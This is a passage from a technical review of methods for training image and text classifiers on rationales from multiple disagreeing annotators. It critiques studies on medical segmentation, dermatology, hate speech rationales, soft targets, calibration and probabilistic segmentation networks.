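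The pancreas accuracies are less impressive than they look. The dataset has 281 scans with tumours and 80 without. Zhang and colleagues describe the test set as balanced, but their precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a set of 241 scans with tumours and 40 without. On that set, a classifier that reported a tumour in every scan would be 85.8% accurate, better than the network trained without markings. The two kinds of scan also came from different collections, so a network could do well partly by recognising the source. MAGI classified about three more scans correctly than mean loss did.

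The results also suggest that accuracy could vary by more than five points between runs of the same method. GRADIA, an earlier method on which MAGI is based, appears to be the same as the consensus method, and the two have identical scores on all five measures for the lung scans. On the pancreas scans, however, GRADIA has an accuracy of 83.1 and the consensus method 88.8. If these were two runs of one method, the difference is due to chance.

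Much of the disagreement was also artificial, because Zhang and colleagues added noise to the outlines by shrinking or enlarging them along the boundary. They mention no separate annotators for the pancreas tumours, so those masks may all be distorted copies of a single outline. At the image size they used, ResNet18's heatmap is a 7 × 7 grid of cells that each cover 32 × 32 pixels, which is too coarse to distinguish outlines that differ by a few pixels. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) reports a similar limitation on non-medical images marked by three people, where classifier heatmaps can overlap the human masks while matching their boundaries less well. MAGI's experiments therefore provide little evidence about what to do when experts point to different places.

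Zhang and colleagues scored the generated masks against a "ground truth" that was a 50% consensus of the outlines. They say they computed it from the noisy outlines, but then the plain consensus of those outlines would have had no error. They report that the plain consensus had a mean squared error of 28.3 on lung scans, against 21.3 for MAGI, so the reference was presumably the consensus before they added noise. The lower error shows that the generator removed some of the noise, but not that it found the right outline where radiologists disagreed. They don't report whether the classifier's heatmaps moved closer to the experts' outlines.

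### Learned weights reward agreement with the model

Zhang and colleagues intend the weights to reduce the influence of noisy annotators, but their formula doesn't measure noise. This follows from the explanation loss, although they don't discuss it. Let dᵤ be the average difference between annotator u's generated masks and the classifier's heatmaps. The loss is then

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

For a given classifier and generator, the loss is linear in the weights. Suppose three annotators have differences of 40, 50 and 60. Equal weights give a loss of 50, while putting all the weight on the first annotator gives 40, the lowest possible loss when the weights must sum to 1. Minimizing the loss therefore moves weight towards the annotator who already agrees most with the model.

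The expert given the most weight may be the least reliable. If the classifier relies on a rib next to the nodule, an annotator whose outline strays onto the rib will get more weight. This moves the training target towards the rib and reinforces the mistake. STAPLE at least compares each expert with an estimate built from the other experts' marks. A faint heatmap also favours the annotator who marks least, because wherever its value is below 0.5, leaving a pixel unmarked gives a smaller difference than marking it.

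The effect may have been small in these experiments. Training on 100 images in batches of 16 for 30 epochs takes 210 updates. If the weights used the same settings as everything else, the Adam optimizer would move each one by only about 0.02 in total at the paper's learning rate of 0.0001, so four weights that started at 0.25 would still be nearly equal. In that case, the learned weights can't explain MAGI's better scores either. Zhang and colleagues don't report the final weights. A developer using this method should check them and compare the result with fixed equal weights.

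### Weighting chest X-ray boxes by agreement

Another approach weights each marking by how many experts agree on it and requires no record of who drew each one. Le, Tran and colleagues (2022) used this weighting in *Learning from Multiple Expert Annotators for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* to train a network that draws boxes around abnormalities on chest X-rays. Those boxes are the network's output rather than rationales for it, but rationales could be weighted the same way.

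The method groups boxes that overlap with an IoU above 0.4 and averages the coordinates in each group. Each merged box gets a confidence score based on the number of boxes in its group, which multiplies the box's loss during training. A box that three radiologists drew counts three times as much as one that a single radiologist drew. Unlike a majority vote, this keeps findings that only one radiologist noticed.

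The data came from VinDr-CXR, in which three radiologists from a group of 17 independently marked each of 15,000 training X-rays. Five radiologists agreed on the boxes for another 3,000 X-rays used for testing. Le and colleagues also made a smaller training set from the scans marked by the three most active radiologists, who had marked 94% of the abnormal scans. The scores below are for that set and are given as mean average precision, the area under the precision–recall curve averaged over types of abnormality. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the reference is at least 0.4.

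| Training boxes | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| One radiologist (three separate models) | 0.121, 0.132 and 0.124 |
| The same three models combined | 0.154 |
| All boxes, not merged | 0.148 |
| Merged boxes, weighted by agreement | 0.158 |

*Improving Object Detection in Medical Image Analysis through Multiple Expert Annotators* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2023), a short version of the work, reports the same figures. On the full training set, merging and weighting raised the score from 0.190 to 0.200. Two other detection networks also improved, from 0.114 to 0.135 and from 0.122 to 0.143 on a stricter measure.

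Using all three radiologists' boxes helped more than merging them did, since training on the unmerged boxes beat training on the best single radiologist's boxes by 0.016. The unmerged boxes already give agreement more influence, because a finding that all three radiologists marked supplies three boxes to learn from. Merging would remove that extra influence, so the weights may mainly restore it, and the benefit of merging may come from averaging the coordinates. Le and colleagues didn't test merging without the weights, so their results can't confirm this.

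In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) used the radiologists' boxes in VinDr-CXR as rationales. They trained classifiers for seven diseases with a penalty for Grad-CAM highlights outside the union of the boxes. The heatmap doesn't have to fill the union, so one that stays within a single radiologist's boxes incurs no penalty, even if it misses another's. Using the union this way is less risky than using it as an exact target.

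As the penalty's weight increased from 0.25 to 1, median accuracy stayed about the same, though some models did worse. A larger share of the heatmap's total intensity fell inside the boxes, but the heatmaps touched fewer of the boxes. The share of the most highlighted pixels inside the boxes also fell, which is odd because the penalty is defined as one minus that share. The formula first converts the heatmap to zeros and ones, which leaves no gradient for training to follow, so the code presumably used a smooth approximation that behaves differently.

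### Reasons from several dermatologists

Dermatology datasets can record what an expert saw separately from where they saw it. For *DermX*, Jalaboi, Faye and colleagues (2022) asked eight dermatologists to diagnose 554 photographs, choose their reasons from a fixed list of skin characteristics, and outline most of these characteristics on the images. An earlier trial with free-text reasons had produced typos and synonyms that would have needed sorting by hand. A shared list avoids this and makes written reasons almost as easy to compare as masks.

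The dermatologists agreed more on which characteristics were present (average F1 between pairs of 0.63) than on where to outline them (0.42). Given one photograph of seborrheic dermatitis, one dermatologist made the correct diagnosis because of a plaque (a broad raised patch). Two others diagnosed acne, one because of clogged pores, small bumps and pustules, and the other because of pustules alone.

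Jalaboi and colleagues discarded the reasons of any dermatologist whose diagnosis didn't match the reference, so only the plaque would remain from these three. They then kept a characteristic if at least one remaining dermatologist had chosen it, and set each pixel's value to the share of dermatologists who had included it. The filter stops the network from learning reasons for the wrong disease, but it also leaks information about the correct diagnosis, because the characteristics come only from people who got it right. This may partly explain why a simple logistic regression that saw only human-selected characteristics scored 0.86 on diagnosis, while the image networks scored 0.79.

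The average diagnosis score stayed at 0.79 with training on the outlines. The effect on the heatmaps varied by characteristic. The scores below are F1 against the merged outlines, except in the second column, which compares pairs of dermatologists.

| Characteristic | Dermatologists' agreement | Heatmap without outline training | Heatmap with outline training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaque | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
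| Scale | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Papule (small bump) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Open comedo (blackhead) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Pustule | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

The heatmaps improved for large, well-defined features and nearly vanished for small ones. The dermatologists' outlines also agreed least on the small features, so these results can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of a coarse heatmap. Scores also vary with the choice of network. *Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova, 2023) compared 11 networks on these data, and their heatmaps scored between 0.35 and 0.46 against the dermatologists' merged outlines.

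A larger project shows how one annotator's habit can spread when experts' annotations are combined by union. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and moles. They were shown the correct diagnosis for each image, then chose the features that justified it and marked where those features appeared. One dermatologist annotated every image, and the other 13 each annotated 200 to 300 lesions. The researchers took the union of the chosen features and merged the marked regions separately.

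Training on these reasons hardly changed balanced accuracy (81%, against 80% for a network trained only on diagnoses), but it moved the heatmaps towards the lesions. The heatmaps' overlap with regions that other clinicians marked rose from 0.39 to 0.48. The network's reasons overlapped with a clinician's (0.27) about as much as two clinicians' reasons overlapped with each other (0.28).

However, its most common reason for calling something a mole was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. One annotator had chosen this reason for most of the moles. This was probably the dermatologist who annotated everything, since nobody else covered enough lesions. Many of the clinicians who later tested the system disagreed with the explanation. When annotations are combined by union and each lesion has only about two annotators, one prolific annotator can determine what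 the network learns. Requiring two annotators to choose a reason would have removed "melanoma simulator" wherever only one chose it, but also many legitimate reasons, because clinicians' choices overlapped so little.

In that study, showing explanations to 116 clinicians increased their trust and confidence but didn't significantly improve their accuracy over AI advice without explanations. In a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

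Newer datasets are extending the shared vocabulary. *SkinCon* (2023) used a list of terms that two dermatologists compiled from standard clinical language. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined SkinCon with three other datasets, giving 20,411 records described with the same 48 attributes. With common terms, researchers can pool reasons across projects, but annotators can still disagree about which terms apply.

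Sometimes disagreement between annotators helps with the diagnosis. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, collected 5,111 outlines of 2,394 skin lesions from 15 annotators. The annotators agreed slightly less on malignant lesions than on benign ones (average Dice of 0.75 against 0.79), probably because malignant lesions tend to have less distinct borders. The difference is too small to diagnose a lesion on its own, because scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.22. But when they trained networks to predict the level of agreement as well as the diagnosis, balanced accuracy improved by an average of 4.2% across several networks and five datasets. The trained networks needed only the image to make a diagnosis, but training them required the annotators' separate outlines.

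## Training on the share of annotators who marked each word

Soft rationales weight individual words or pixels by annotator agreement, as the X-ray boxes were weighted. If one of three annotators marks a word or pixel, it counts as 1/3, whereas a majority vote would count it as 0.

### Losses for a soft target

Attention weights sum to one, so developers usually rescale the shares to do the same. If "immigration", "liberal" and "idiot" from the HateXplain post about immigration were a complete text, their shares of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 would add up to 2. Dividing each by 2 would give a target of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

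Four losses are in common use. In the formulas, rᵢ is the target for word i and aᵢ is the model's attention to it.

- Squared error: (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²
- Soft cross-entropy: −Σ rᵢ log aᵢ
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another: Σ rᵢ log(rᵢ/aᵢ)
- Inverse KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions: Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/rᵢ)

The table shows their values for two models, using base-2 logarithms. The first model puts almost no attention on "idiot", much as a model trained on the majority mask would. The second spreads its attention evenly.

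| Loss | Attention 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | Attention 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Soft cross-entropy | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.46 |
| KL divergence | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Inverse KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0 |

Squared error is slightly lower for the model that ignores "idiot", but that model's KL divergence is almost four times the other's. A developer who wants a soft target to protect minority marks should therefore prefer KL divergence, which grows without limit as attention to a marked word approaches zero. Inverse KL penalises neglected words less, but it is infinite if the model gives any attention to a word that nobody marked. Because most words in a post are unmarked, a developer using inverse KL has to add a small constant to the target, and the size of that constant determines the penalty for attention to those words.

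Soft cross-entropy always exceeds KL divergence by 1.46 in this example. The difference is the entropy of the target, which doesn't depend on the model, so the two losses should train the model the same way.

The order of averaging and rescaling also matters. Suppose one annotator marks all of "women are terrible drivers" and another marks only "terrible". Averaging the masks and then rescaling gives "terrible" 0.4 and each other word 0.2. Rescaling each mask first gives "terrible" 0.625 and each other word 0.125. Averaging first gives every mark equal weight, so annotators who highlight more words have more influence, whereas rescaling first gives every annotator equal weight.

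### Hard and soft targets on two hate speech datasets

Muscato and colleagues compared hard and soft targets on HateXplain and HateBRXplain, using two ways of training on rationales. One was supervised rational attention (SRA), Eilertsen and colleagues' attention training method. The other was masked rationale prediction (MRP), in which the model first learns to predict human marks, half of which are hidden from it, and then learns the labels with no further rationale loss.

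The hard setting used majority labels and majority masks, and the soft setting used the annotators' shares for both. Between these were "intermediate" settings, which kept the majority label but replaced the mask with the union or with randomly sampled words. Muscato and colleagues tried several losses and reported the best configurations. These are their results for SRA on HateXplain (JSD compares the model's label distribution with the annotators'):

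| Rationale target | Accuracy | JSD (lower is better) | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority mask | 0.696 | 0.180 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| Union | 0.674 | 0.124 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| Random words | 0.659 | 0.131 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| Soft, cross-entropy | 0.687 | 0.118 | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 |
| Soft, KL | 0.684 | 0.120 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

And on HateBRXplain:

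| Rationale target | Accuracy | JSD (lower is better) | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority mask | 0.904 | 0.061 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.897 | 0.063 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random words | 0.904 | 0.061 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Soft, cross-entropy | 0.896 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 |
| Soft, KL | 0.909 | 0.048 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

In English, moving from hard targets to soft ones with KL cut the divergence by a third and raised AUPRC by 0.045. Accuracy fell by 0.012, or about 23 test posts, a difference that could come from changing the random seed. In Portuguese, the divergence also fell, but so did all three measures of agreement with human masks, and IoU F1 dropped from 0.716 to 0.429. Annotators agree much more in the Portuguese dataset, HateBRXplain, than in the English one, HateXplain, so there was less disagreement for soft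 targets to preserve.

Muscato and colleagues conclude that both hard and soft metrics favour "softer" representations. They count the union and random masks as softer, although both contain only zeros and ones. MRP's results also fit the conclusion poorly. On HateXplain, soft training with KL raised MRP's divergence from 0.125 to 0.139 and lowered its AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.435, although its IoU F1 rose from 0.141 to 0.498. In Portuguese, MRP's divergence also rose, from 0.056 to at least 0.064.

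Soft rationales probably explain little of the drop in SRA's divergence on HateXplain. With majority labels, union masks already lowered it to 0.124, and random words lowered it to 0.131. The majority-mask model's divergence of 0.180 was the highest reported for any model, so almost any alternative would look like an improvement. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are identical to those Eilertsen and colleagues published. Some of the baseline scores may therefore come from that earlier paper, so differences in code could explain part of the drop.

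The soft setting also changed the labels, the masks and the loss functions at once. A cleaner test would be to train every model on soft labels with the same loss and change only the masks.

The two soft rows show how much implementation can matter. Training with cross-entropy or KL should produce nearly the same model, yet token F1 on HateXplain was 0.474 with cross-entropy and 0.681 with KL. That gap is seven times the gap between the hard model and the soft KL model. Muscato and colleagues don't give a formula for cross-entropy on rationales, so their version may have used a differently scaled target. They also trained each configuration with a single random seed, so chance may have contributed.

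Their significance tests compared pairs of metrics, such as accuracy and soft accuracy, across about ten models. On HateXplain, no differences between "hard" and "soft" were significant, and on HateBRXplain, four of six were. These results don't settle whether training on soft targets is better than training on hard ones, because the tests didn't compare models trained on each.

Soft accuracy is a questionable metric because it rewards overconfidence in the majority label. It multiplies the model's probability for each label by the share of annotators who chose that label, and adds the results. If two of three annotators chose hate speech and one chose offensive, a model that matches those shares exactly scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56, while a model that gives hate speech a probability of 1 scores 0.67. JSD is therefore a better guide to whether a model has learned the disagreement.

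On the immigration post, the hard SRA model highlighted exactly the six words in the majority mask, and the soft model highlighted exactly the nine words in the union. Muscato and colleagues take this as a sign that soft training captures more varied rationales. However, a plain list of highlighted words doesn't show that only one person marked "idiot" while everyone marked "immigration". Soft explanations would need shading or numbers to show users that difference.

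### Does it matter which words people marked?

Training on random words gave the highest IoU F1 of any target on HateXplain, 0.557. This probably doesn't mean that a model can learn to highlight the right words without learning anything about which words people chose, because Eilertsen and colleagues' model hardly matched the human masks without rationale training.

Muscato and colleagues describe the random target only as randomly sampled tokens, and they don't state which mask they scored the model against. They may have sampled from the words that annotators had marked, in which case the target still contained human information. Or they may have scored each model against the same type of mask as its training target. Suppose random masks cover about half of each post and a model simply highlights every word. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its token F1 is 0.67, and its IoU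 exceeds 0.5 on about half of the posts. The reported scores of 0.635 and 0.557 are close to that. (The IoU scores presumably use the usual 0.5 threshold, despite the printed formula.)

Scoring each model against its own type of target is circular, because each model then has a different definition of success. Using one merged mask for every model also favours whichever model trained on it. HateBRXplain has two annotators, so its majority mask can only be their union or their intersection. The union model's results differ greatly from the majority model's, so the majority mask was presumably the intersection. The annotators' average IoU is 0.67, so even a perfect copy of the union would score only about 0.67 against the intersection. Scoring every model against each annotator's original mask would be fairer.

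Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, ran a better-documented control. For each text, they randomly drew as many words as people had marked, avoiding the human-marked words where possible. They trained attention on either the human-marked words or the random ones. Their experiments covered movie reviews, hate speech and political stance, with two language models, five rationale losses and three random seeds. For HateXplain, the human target included every word that at least one annotator had marked.

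Random words often improved classification about as much as human-marked words, although the researchers had expected the human-marked words to do better. They argue that any rationale loss adds noise to training, which makes it harder for the model to memorise the examples. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that memorising was the only way to fit the training data. An ordinary BERT model began to overfit after about 100 steps, but models with a rationale loss did not, whether their target was human-marked or random words.

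Human and random words don't always give similar results. With 500 HateXplain posts, the DeBERTa language model reached an F1 of 0.69 to 0.71 on human words with four of the five losses, compared with 0.45 to 0.64 on random words and 0.39 with no rationale loss. The random-word scores varied widely between seeds, so some of those runs may have barely learned the task. With all 14,102 training posts, the advantage disappeared, and F1 was 0.72 to 0.73 on human words and 0.71 to 0.74 on random ones.

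Human words also helped when the training data contained a misleading shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 movie reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, so that positive reviews used exclamation marks and negative ones used question marks. The random targets never included these marks. When 75% of the reviews contained the shortcut, BERT without a rationale loss had an F1 of only 0.55 on unaltered reviews. The rationale losses had these effects:

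| Rationale loss | F1 with human words | F1 with random words |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| KL divergence | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Absolute error | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Attention mass (penalises attention to unmarked words) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Order loss (ranks marked words above unmarked ones) | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Even training on the words that annotators marked did not remove the shortcut. On reviews with the punctuation reversed, all of these BERT models had an F1 of 0.01 or less.

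Herrewijnen and colleagues also checked whether the models relied on different words after training. They used SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution to a prediction, and measured how often a human-marked word ranked above an unmarked one. For DeBERTa trained on the full HateXplain data with KL loss, the human-marked word received more attention 82% of the time when the model was trained on human-marked words and 56% when it was trained on random words. With SHAP scores, the figures were 68% and 65%. Training on human-marked words had moved attention towards them but hardly changed which words the model's predictions appeared to rely on. A higher AUPRC after soft training could be equally superficial, since AUPRC also measures attention.

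Human marks carry useful information when they determine what the model can read. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tested BERT on a reading comprehension dataset in which people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Accuracy rose from 68% on the full text to 74% when the model saw only the question and the marked sentences. Randomly deleting about 40% of the marked words erased the gain, while adding the same number of irrelevant words reduced accuracy much less. This is a reason to keep words that only a minority marked, as soft targets and the union both do. But on two other datasets, the advantage disappeared once less than about 90% of the marked words remained. None of these tests involved training attention.

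Randomizing labels does far more harm than randomizing rationales. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained an image classifier on the spread of human labels for each photograph. When they shuffled these distributions between photographs, accuracy fell from 87% to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Random rationales probably do so little harm because the model still receives the correct label for every text.

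### Calibration in medical imaging

Medical imaging researchers have tested soft targets mainly for calibration, meaning whether a model's probabilities match how often something happens. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) defines vote shares as calibrated if an answer with 60% of the votes is correct 60% of the time, which requires a known correct answer. A model can instead be calibrated to the annotators, so that 60% of experts mark the pixels it gives a value of 0.6. Only calibration to the annotators makes sense where experts legitimately disagree.

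*Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty* (Lemay, Gros and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of using several experts' outlines: a STAPLE mask, the average mask, and one expert's mask chosen at random in each epoch. The networks were trained to outline the spinal cord in 40 scans, with outlines from four experts per scan, and multiple sclerosis lesions in 15 patients, with outlines from seven experts per patient. Conventional training turned every target into zeros and ones, so the average became a majority vote. Soft training kept the fractions and used a regression loss.

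The table shows the mean squared difference between the network's output and the experts' average, multiplied by 10,000. Lower is better.

| Target | Spinal grey matter, conventional | Spinal grey matter, soft | Lesions, conventional | Lesions, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPLE | 1.05 | 0.96 | 7.78 | 5.71 |
| Average | 1.18 | 1.14 | 7.91 | 5.55 |
| Random expert | 0.98 | 0.90 | 8.21 | 5.01 |

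Soft training helped with every target, and for lesions it mattered much more than the choice of target. It also reduced the average calibration error from 16.2% to 2.9% on the spinal cord scans and from 20.4% to 2.4% on the lesions. A network trained this way produced softer edges even when its target was a STAPLE mask of zeros and ones.

Averaging combined with soft training made the networks underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their probabilities implied. This is partly an artefact of measuring calibration against the STAPLE mask, as Lemay and colleagues did, because He found that this mask is usually close to the average mask with a low cut-off. A pixel marked by five of seven experts will therefore almost always be in the STAPLE mask. A network that reproduced the experts' share perfectly would give this pixel a probability of 0.71, be right nearly every time,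 and so look underconfident.

Lemay and colleagues also compared the networks with the experts' average. The networks trained on that average still overstated the experts' disagreement, and the random-expert networks came closer to the average than they did, so the choice of reference doesn't explain everything. The two training targets would have the same optimum under squared error, but Lemay and colleagues used a different regression loss, which may explain why the networks behaved differently.

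The accuracy results have the same circularity, because Lemay and colleagues scored the outlines against STAPLE masks, which they acknowledge favours networks trained on STAPLE. Those networks did best on the spinal cord, while networks trained on the averaged target had the best combined score on lesions.

The comparison between averaging and sampling is cleaner for labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that drawing one annotator's label per epoch has the same expected loss as training on the averaged labels with soft cross-entropy, but with more random variation where annotators disagree. With the full set of human labels for each photograph, the two methods performed equally well, and both had a calibration error of about 0.019, against 0.070 for majority vote. With only five labels per photograph, sampling matched the full distribution slightly better than averaging did (a loss of 0.560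 against 0.586). The experiments used only five seeds, but sampling also did better with 10, 25 and 50 labels. Rationale datasets seldom have more than three masks per item, so sampling a whole mask in each epoch is worth trying instead of averaging.

*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) found a similar benefit on text. An ensemble trained on repeated draws from the pooled annotator labels matched the spread of opinion better than a single model trained with soft cross-entropy. On one dataset, the squared error of the ensemble's probabilities was 0.064, while the highest error among the compared methods was 0.161. Another ensemble, designed to classify well, had the best F1 but matched the annotators less closely. Using several models may explain some of the gain over the single model.

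A developer can also adjust a model's scores after training. In *TwinTrack*, Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline pancreatic tumours. They then used 40 scans, each marked by five experts, to fit an increasing curve that converts the score for each pixel into the share of experts who would mark it. On 64 test scans, this reduced the calibration error from 0.0156 to 0.0147 and raised a soft-mask version of the Dice score from 0.553 to 0.569. The calibration gain is small partly because most pixels are obvious background.

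They also fitted a separate curve to each expert and averaged the five curves. This gave a much worse calibration error of 0.0209 and a soft Dice score of 0.307. The result is odd because the two approaches should differ only where the fitting stopped an expert's curve from going down. If five experts marked 20%, 40%, 60%, 40% and 40% of the pixels with a certain score, the average is 40% whether the developer averages before or after fitting. Something else in the implementation probably caused the gap, so the improvement over the unadjusted network is better evidence for using shares.

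Soft targets don't always require several annotators. For *Confidence-Based Annotation Of Brain Tumours In Ultrasound* (2025), annotators recorded how confident they were about where a tumour ended. Along the tumour margin, these confidence values correlated at 0.8 with the variation between outlines by four professionals. A network trained on the confidence values was better calibrated than one trained on hard outlines. Confidence ratings could therefore locate blurred edges with fewer annotators, but one person's confidence can't reveal an interpretation that person didn't think of.

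### What averaging removes

A soft rationale keeps the number of people who marked each word but loses which words they marked together. Consider two annotators and two words:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Case A:** annotator 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Case A:** annotator 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Case A:** soft rationale | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Case B:** annotator 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Case B:** annotator 2 | 0 | 0 |
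| **Case B:** soft rationale | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In case A, each annotator found a different word sufficient. In case B, one annotator relied on both words and the other saw nothing worth marking. A model trained on the soft rationale receives the same target in both cases. More annotators would make the shares more precise but would not distinguish the two cases.

Rescaling the shares to sum to one removes still more information about disagreement. If one of three annotators marks a single word and the other two mark nothing, the word's share is 1/3, but rescaling raises it to 1, as if all three had marked it. A developer can avoid this by having the model predict a separate probability for each word instead of supervising attention.

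Training on shares also loses the link between each annotator's reasons and label. In the immigration post, "culture", "refugees" and "idiot" each have a share of 1/3, and so does the label "offensive". All three marks and the label came from annotator 2. The soft targets would be the same if annotator 1 had marked "culture", annotator 2 "refugees" and annotator 3 "idiot", so the model can't learn that the annotator who marked the insult also chose the milder label.

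## Keeping each annotator's explanation separate

Averaging discards information about which words each annotator marked together, but a model that outputs whole masks can preserve it. For example, if two annotators each marked a different word, the model should mark only the first word half the time and only the second word the other half.

Models that keep annotators' explanations separate are designed either to produce the range of plausible explanations, regardless of who would give each one, or to reproduce the explanation a particular annotator would give. The second approach requires a record of who gave each rationale and enough examples from each person to learn how they differ from the others.

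### Sampling whole outlines

Much of this work goes back to the Probabilistic U-Net, which Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues developed for medical scans in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (2018). An ordinary U-Net, a network widely used to outline structures in images, gives one answer per image. The probabilistic version adds a short list of random numbers (six worked best), called a latent variable, that selects one way of outlining the image.

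1. A "prior" network reads the image and predicts a mean and a variance for each of the six numbers.
2. The program draws six numbers from that distribution.
3. It attaches them to the U-Net's final features at every pixel, and a few small layers turn the result into a mask.
4. To get another mask, it repeats steps 2 and 3 with new numbers.

The same six numbers apply to every pixel, so each mask is a single reading of the whole image. During training, a "posterior" network receives the image and one expert's mask, and predicts which numbers would reproduce that mask. The loss penalises any difference between the output and the expert's mask, plus the KL divergence between the distributions of the posterior network and the prior network, which receives only the image. The KL penalty trains the prior network to cover the numbers that experts' masks require. Each training step uses one randomly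 chosen expert's mask, and the network is never given the expert's identity.

Kohl and colleagues tested whether the network's outputs have the right frequencies by randomly renaming five kinds of object in street scenes, such as "car" to "car 2". This gave each scene 32 possible labelings with known probabilities between 0.5% and 10.9%, and the network reproduced those probabilities closely. Real scans are harder to check because each has only a few masks. In one lung scan from the paper, one of four radiologists saw no lesion. A version of the network with two latent numbers placed this radiologist's empty mask almost four standard deviations from the centre of its distribution, which suggests the network would leave the scan unmarked much less than a quarter of the time.

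### Scoring a set of outputs against a set of experts

IoU and Dice compare one mask with another, but here a set of outputs has to be compared with a set of experts' masks. The usual measure is the generalized energy distance. If the distance between two masks is 1 − IoU, then

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an output and an expert's mask) − (average distance between two outputs) − (average distance between two experts' masks)

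Lower scores are better, and identical sets score 0. The first term penalises outputs that don't resemble the experts' masks, and the second rewards variety among the outputs. The last two averages include each mask paired with itself, at a distance of 0.

The measure rewards outputs for being diverse even when they fit badly, as Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities*. They proposed using the Hungarian algorithm, which MAGI also uses, to match outputs to experts one to one, then averaging the IoU of the pairs. The table applies both measures to the example from the section on voting, in which three radiologists outlined a row of ten pixels.

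| Model's outputs | Energy distance (lower is better) | Matched IoU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Each radiologist's outline once | 0 | 1 |
| Radiologist 2's outline every time | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| The majority mask every time | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Ten masks elsewhere in the scan that overlap nothing | 0.54 | 0 |

By energy distance, ten useless masks beat the majority mask. Matched IoU avoids this.

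Energy distance also depends on how many outputs the tester draws, so scores are comparable only when that number is the same. The Probabilistic U-Net scored 0.811 on lung scans with one output, 0.388 with four, 0.321 with eight and 0.287 with 16. The formula produces this fall without any change in the model. With n outputs, 1/n of the pairs match a mask with itself, which lowers the reward for variety, and this effect shrinks as n grows. Kohl and colleagues took the fall as a sign of better matching and more diversity, but the expression 0.252 + 0.559/n reproduces all four scores to within 0.004.

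The six numbers in the earlier network control the whole image, so they can't easily vary two lesions independently. The hierarchical 2019 network has latent variables at several scales. The coarsest learned to control whether there was a lesion at all, and the finest adjusted its edge. On scans where all four radiologists had found a lesion, matched IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.47.

### Outlining like a particular expert

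Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation*, designed ProSeg both to imitate individual experts and to show the range of their opinions. It has two latent variables, one for the expert's preferences and one for the ambiguity of the image. During training, the network learns to reproduce each expert's mask, rebuild the image from the ambiguity variable and identify the expert from the preference variable. To imitate an expert, the network samples only from the distributions of the expert the user names. To show the range of opinion, it also samples the preferences at random.

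One of the two test datasets was LIDC-IDRI, the lung scans used for MAGI. Twelve radiologists contributed to LIDC-IDRI, and no fixed group of four marked every scan. Liu and colleagues followed earlier work in sorting each image's four masks by area and treating each rank as a virtual annotator. ProSeg's average Dice score against these virtual annotators was 90.3%, compared with 89.2% for D-Persona, an earlier two-stage method. However, the result concerns only outline size, because the virtual annotator with the largest masks is a different radiologist from one scan to the next.

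The other dataset is a better test of personalization. It has MRI scans of 120 patients with cancer of the nasopharynx (the upper part of the throat), and the same four radiologists marked each scan. The table gives the Dice score (%) against each radiologist's own outlines.

| Method | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Radiologist 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate U-Net for each radiologist | 85.9 | 77.1 | 77.4 | 74.3 | 78.7 |
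| D-Persona | 85.9 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 81.0 |
| ProSeg | 87.5 | 79.4 | 80.7 | 80.8 | 82.1 |

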